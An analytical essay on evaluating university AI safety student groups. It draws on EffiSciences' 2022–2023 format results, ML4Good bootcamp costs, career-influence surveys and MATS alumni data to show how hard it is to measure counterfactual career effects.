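There is little doubt that the groups cause attendance at their meetings, but their effects on students' knowledge and career plans are harder to isolate. Organisers could give students a short test before and after a course, but students who sign up for one also read the news and watch videos, so they would have learned something anyway. Career plans are even more sensitive to outside events. For example, a student who joined a group in autumn 2022 and wanted to work on AI safety by the following summer may have been influenced by ChatGPT, which OpenAI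 released that November.

People often start working in the field years later, after several programmes have helped them. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, is an example in Asya's article on capacity-building. Kidd co-organised an EA group in Queensland, took AGI Safety Fundamentals, joined the MATS pilot and attended a workshop in Berkeley. The organisers of all four could truthfully list Kidd as a success, so adding up their totals would count one career four times.

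A group's counterfactual effect on careers is a difference between two shares:

effect = share of members who enter the field − share of the same people who would have entered it without the group

Organisers can count how many members go on to work on AI safety, but they have to guess how many would have done so anyway. Figures from an online alignment course show how much that guess matters. Of 342 people who took the course in 2022, 123 (36%) later worked roughly full-time on AI safety, but 18 of them had already done so before the course. Of the remaining 105, only 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers thought most of these 20 would not otherwise be in the field. The other 85 already wanted to enter it and said the course had sped them up. The course may therefore have brought in between 6% and 31% of its participants, depending on how many of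 the 85 would have entered the field without it.

### A year of trying formats in France

Students from the écoles normales supérieures founded EffiSciences in January 2022. It tried more formats than any other student group on the continent and published its failures as well as its successes. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, who also worked on climate change and biological risks. Three of its members, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, reported the results that year. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

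| Format | Participants | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | 4% |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
| Turing Seminar, taught three times | 40 | 5 looking for further training | 12.5% |
| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Three one-day trainings | 45 | None reported | – |

The bootcamps look far better than everything else, and chance can't explain the gap. Even with just 36 participants, sampling error only widens the 44% rate to a range of about 30% to 60%. The hackathon rate may be too high, because Dana and colleagues give 150 as the total for both events but say the first alone drew about 150.

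The figures in the table still can't be ranked against each other, because they measure different outcomes. Someone who stayed in contact might just have answered an email, while someone counted as highly involved was already working on the problem in some way. If EffiSciences had counted how many bootcamp participants were still in contact, the share would probably have been close to 100%.

The participants also differed from the start. Bootcamp participants spent ten days in a country lodge, where they programmed for about seven hours a day at first and spent their evenings on talks and AI safety reading. People who do that are unusually motivated. Students in the Turing Seminar earned credit for ten two-hour sessions, so some may have wanted a course on AI more than a career in safety. If 12 of the 16 highly involved bootcamp participants would have become so without the bootcamp, but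 none of the five seminar students would have looked for further training without the seminar, the bootcamp's effect would be 4 in 36, or 11%, slightly below the seminar's 12.5%. These assumptions are invented, but nothing EffiSciences measured rules them out.

ML4Good has since become more selective. A typical bootcamp takes about 20 of 130 to 150 applicants, and the organisers care more about motivation and plans than technical background. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes participants' later careers weaker evidence of the bootcamp's effect.

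Participants also moved from one format to another. EffiSciences considered its training days a good filter for the bootcamps, so someone might attend a training day, go on to a bootcamp and be counted only in the bootcamp's results. A group that dropped its talks and training days because no results were credited to them might later get fewer good applicants for its bootcamp.

The gap is also smaller when cost is taken into account. The bootcamps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 per person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 per person who became highly involved. By this measure, the bootcamps did about twice as well as the hackathons, rather than 22 times as well. These costs don't seem to include volunteers' time, and bootcamps require a lot of it.

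Dana and colleagues concluded that the talks had failed to engage students and that individual conversations were necessary. They also thought they had spent too much on the hackathons, and would have preferred an event where students discussed the risks instead of writing code. The seminar was not an efficient way to engage people either, but it gave EffiSciences credibility with universities whose graduates include many of France's leading AI researchers.

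### 43 people and 23 full-time equivalents

To compare formats on one scale, EffiSciences estimated "counterfactual full-time equivalents": how much work on AI safety people would do in the following months because of EffiSciences. For one person, the calculation would look like this:

counterfactual full-time equivalent = share of full-time work × share of that work due to the programme

If a student spends half their working time on AI safety, and there is a 60% chance that they would not have done so without the programme, they would count as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. EffiSciences estimated a total of 7.4 for the two bootcamps, an average of 3.7 each. Across all its activities, it counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work came to 23 full-time equivalents.

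The organisers made these estimates while they were raising money. The estimates rely on forecasts of how much students would work, which could be wrong because students' plans change with exams and job offers. They also depend on what each person would have done otherwise, and Dana and colleagues don't explain how they judged this. They describe the 23 as the time these people spend working, so it may not exclude work by those who would have entered the field anyway. If a third of the work would have happened without EffiSciences, the figure drops to about 15.

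"Highly engaged" covers internships and policy work, but also studying, writing blog posts and facilitating courses. So someone who takes a course and then teaches it counts as a success, even if none of their students ever works on AI safety.

Not all 43 people came through the programmes. The bootcamps and hackathons account for 19, and adding the five seminar students and two people who were going to teach the seminar makes at most 26. EffiSciences also counted the effect that founding its AI safety unit had on the founders and volunteers, who probably make up most of the remaining 17. That effect is real, since organising often leads to a career in the field, but a group that copied only the courses would be unlikely to reach the same total.

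EffiSciences did not count the people reached by spin-off groups. One such group, Lausanne AI Alignment, grew out of the first bootcamp and held its own in February 2023.

### Study groups that stopped and a meeting that grew

In November 2022, EffiSciences put 20 students into four self-study groups to work on AI safety projects. Most had already attended a bootcamp. The organisers hoped that weekly discussions would keep members accountable to one another and reduce the need for mentors.

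The groups that met online had trouble finding times to meet and soon stopped. Some members lost motivation or ran out of time once they were on their own. They could ask the organisers for help, but nobody did. Dana and colleagues recommend that anyone who tries this again should set a minimum task for each week, encourage weekly meetings and provide mentoring at least every three weeks.

More than half of the 20 had been to a bootcamp, so at least 11 of the 36 bootcamp participants joined a scheme that didn't work well. Some of them may have stayed involved in other ways, but a student's enthusiasm on the last day of a bootcamp is a poor guide to what they will do a few months later.

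A simpler format did better. EffiSciences met every Friday at the École normale supérieure in Paris for a talk, a discussion and some coworking. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. Members didn't have to arrange anything, and they could miss a week without letting down a group of five. However, these figures only measure attendance over two months, and the study groups might also have seemed successful if someone had counted their attendance early enough.

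The harder problem was that many students who then wanted to do research couldn't find a first internship or programme. Turing Seminar students who looked for a safety internship in France found none. EffiSciences had taken on one research intern, planned to offer more places, and was considering a research lab in Paris.

### What became of the programme

Members of EffiSciences founded CeSIA in March 2024. By the end of that year, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, and was working on policy and research as well as teaching. The Turing Seminar has outlasted many student groups. *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026) lists it as a current course, four years after it started, and reports that more than 1,000 students have used the AI Safety Atlas, which grew out of the seminar.

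ML4Good became a separate organisation, and its bootcamps spread to Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil and Colombia. Good Ventures, a foundation advised by Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of £709,496 over two years for the bootcamps. ML4Good (2026) announced four more bootcamps in Europe for the summer of 2026. They last eight days, are free for participants and have technical and governance tracks.

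These organisations are better evidence than the 23 full-time equivalents, because anyone can check that they exist and pay staff. They probably wouldn't exist in this form without EffiSciences, but the same organisers might have founded something else without it. The success of a national body with employees also doesn't show what five volunteers in Tilburg can achieve.

### The survey behind a common claim

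The AI Safety Seeding Initiative tells potential founders that in a 2023 survey, involvement in a university group was "the single most common career influence". This is almost certainly the survey by Asya's team at Open Philanthropy, in which 82 of 329 respondents named a university group among their four main influences. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came second with 66, and effective altruism conferences third with 38.

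The team gave respondents no list of influences to choose from. Respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff of AI companies and research organisations as well as promising people early in their careers. The claim is therefore accurate, but three quarters of respondents didn't name a university group.

The ranking also depends on how the team sorted the answers. University groups worldwide formed one category, while each writer had their own. Seven writers or blogs, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Peter Singer and Nick Bostrom, received 106 mentions in total. Some people probably named more than one, so the number of people was smaller, but a single category for writing might well have come first.

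Open Philanthropy funded many of the programmes it asked about, and Asya acknowledges that this may have prompted respondents to think of them. Some organisations that supplied respondents also ran such programmes. The team tries to correct for these problems when it uses the data.

The survey's main limitation as evidence about continental AI safety groups is its age. It mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when few of these groups existed, so most of the groups respondents named must have been effective altruism chapters or groups in Britain and the United States.

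In an earlier survey by the same funder, the team gave "impact points" to 66 groups, nearly all of them effective altruism groups (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). University groups received 64% of the points, or 76% when some respondents' answers were given more weight. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all points, or 53% with the weighting. That left 20% to 23% for all other university groups in the world, including every one in continental Europe. The four leading universities had some of the oldest groups, so newer ones may since have caught up. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, which suggests that organising influenced them more than attending did.

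Both surveys started with people who had succeeded and asked how they got there. They don't show what share of a student group's members will succeed, which is what a group needs to know. The 2023 survey would look the same whether its 82 people came from groups with 1,000 members in total, of whom about 8% succeeded, or from groups with 20,000 members, of whom about 0.4% succeeded.

### Newer evidence

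There seems to be no newer survey that reports continental student groups separately. The most recent evaluation from a university group is American. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in one academic year. They call it an outlier year, and advise other groups to look for promising people during the introductory course and invest heavily in them.

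Georgia Tech's figures also show why organisers should count plans separately from jobs. In spring 2022, about 15 of the 33 people on its course planned to work in AI safety. That is nearly the same as the number of positions counted in an exceptional year, but it measures only intentions after a single course. Nobody appears to have published what those people went on to do.

MATS has asked its alumni directly what would have happened without the programme, though its participants are much further into their careers than student group members. In 2024, 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" could mean a one in five chance, so the combined figure is hard to interpret. If all 72 answered this question, the share among all alumni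 could be from 36% to 90%, depending on what the others would have said.

### Who is missing from the results

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own careers. They may credit a group because they liked it, or forget other influences, such as a book they read two years earlier. Field-builders can reply that nobody is better placed to know what changed these people's minds, and the details sometimes make an account convincing. For example, Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading group, met the head of Redwood Research at one of its retreats, and now works there. They probably would not have met without the group. EffiSciences also found that personal contact mattered more than talks. But Asya acknowledges choosing the stories, and they don't show how many people attended a retreat without making a useful contact.

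Self-selection is a harder objection to answer. Dana and colleagues advise organisers to concentrate on a very small number of people, whom they can recognise beforehand because they are exceptionally bright or motivated. If organisers can recognise these people, other programmes probably can too, and some of them would have entered the field on their own. EffiSciences replies that even very able students often don't realise they could do useful work within two years, so much of the benefit comes from getting them started. This is plausible, and it implies that groups mostly bring careers forward, so a group that gets someone into research a year early should be credited with one year of work rather than a whole career.

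The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who leave. ML4Good lists alumni at the European Commission and the UK's AI Security Institute, but the list doesn't show how many participants never found a job in the field. The German course survey also missed most participants, since only about 26 of 123 replied. An organiser could learn more by choosing 20 former participants at random and phoning until nearly all of them had answered, which would take a few evenings.

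### More recruits than places

Even a perfect count of new recruits could overstate a group's effect on the field. Suppose 30 people are qualified for ten research jobs and a group trains ten more. Employers still hire ten people, perhaps slightly better ones, so the group hasn't added ten researchers even if its members get all ten jobs.

EffiSciences described the existing routes into research as "clogged" and tried to create places of its own. CeSIA's eight jobs are a modest result of that approach. One reader of Asya's article expected Anthropic donors to bring much more money into the field, leaving good people and projects as the main shortage. Even if that happens, a student in Paris will still need someone to use the money to set up a supervised internship.

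Another reader thought it might already be too late to recruit people for research, because perhaps half of those who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Someone replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research anyway, and that people do more good by helping others understand the situation. If so, groups should probably give governance and communication more attention than most of their syllabuses do.

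Some recruits may also end up making AI more capable. One defence is that the safety field is so small that sending equal numbers into safety and capabilities would still raise safety's share of researchers. With 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, for example, adding 500 to each would lower the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The 500 new capability researchers would still speed up development, so this defence only works for someone who cares about the ratio. A commenter from MATS put the split among its alumni at eight in safety for every one in capabilities. The concern applies less to the Turing Seminar, because many of its students were going to become AI researchers anyway. It applies more to a group that persuades a mathematics student to take up machine learning and then has no safety project to offer.

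A group can also do harm by pushing people towards work that doesn't suit them. One critic of capacity-building had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Someone replied that the field needs operations staff and communicators as well as researchers, and that able people often stay out because they underestimate themselves. The same person said Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to other work consider that work, without discouraging those who might read too much into a rejection. A student organiser can do this more easily in conversation, by asking what someone would do if they had never heard of AI safety.
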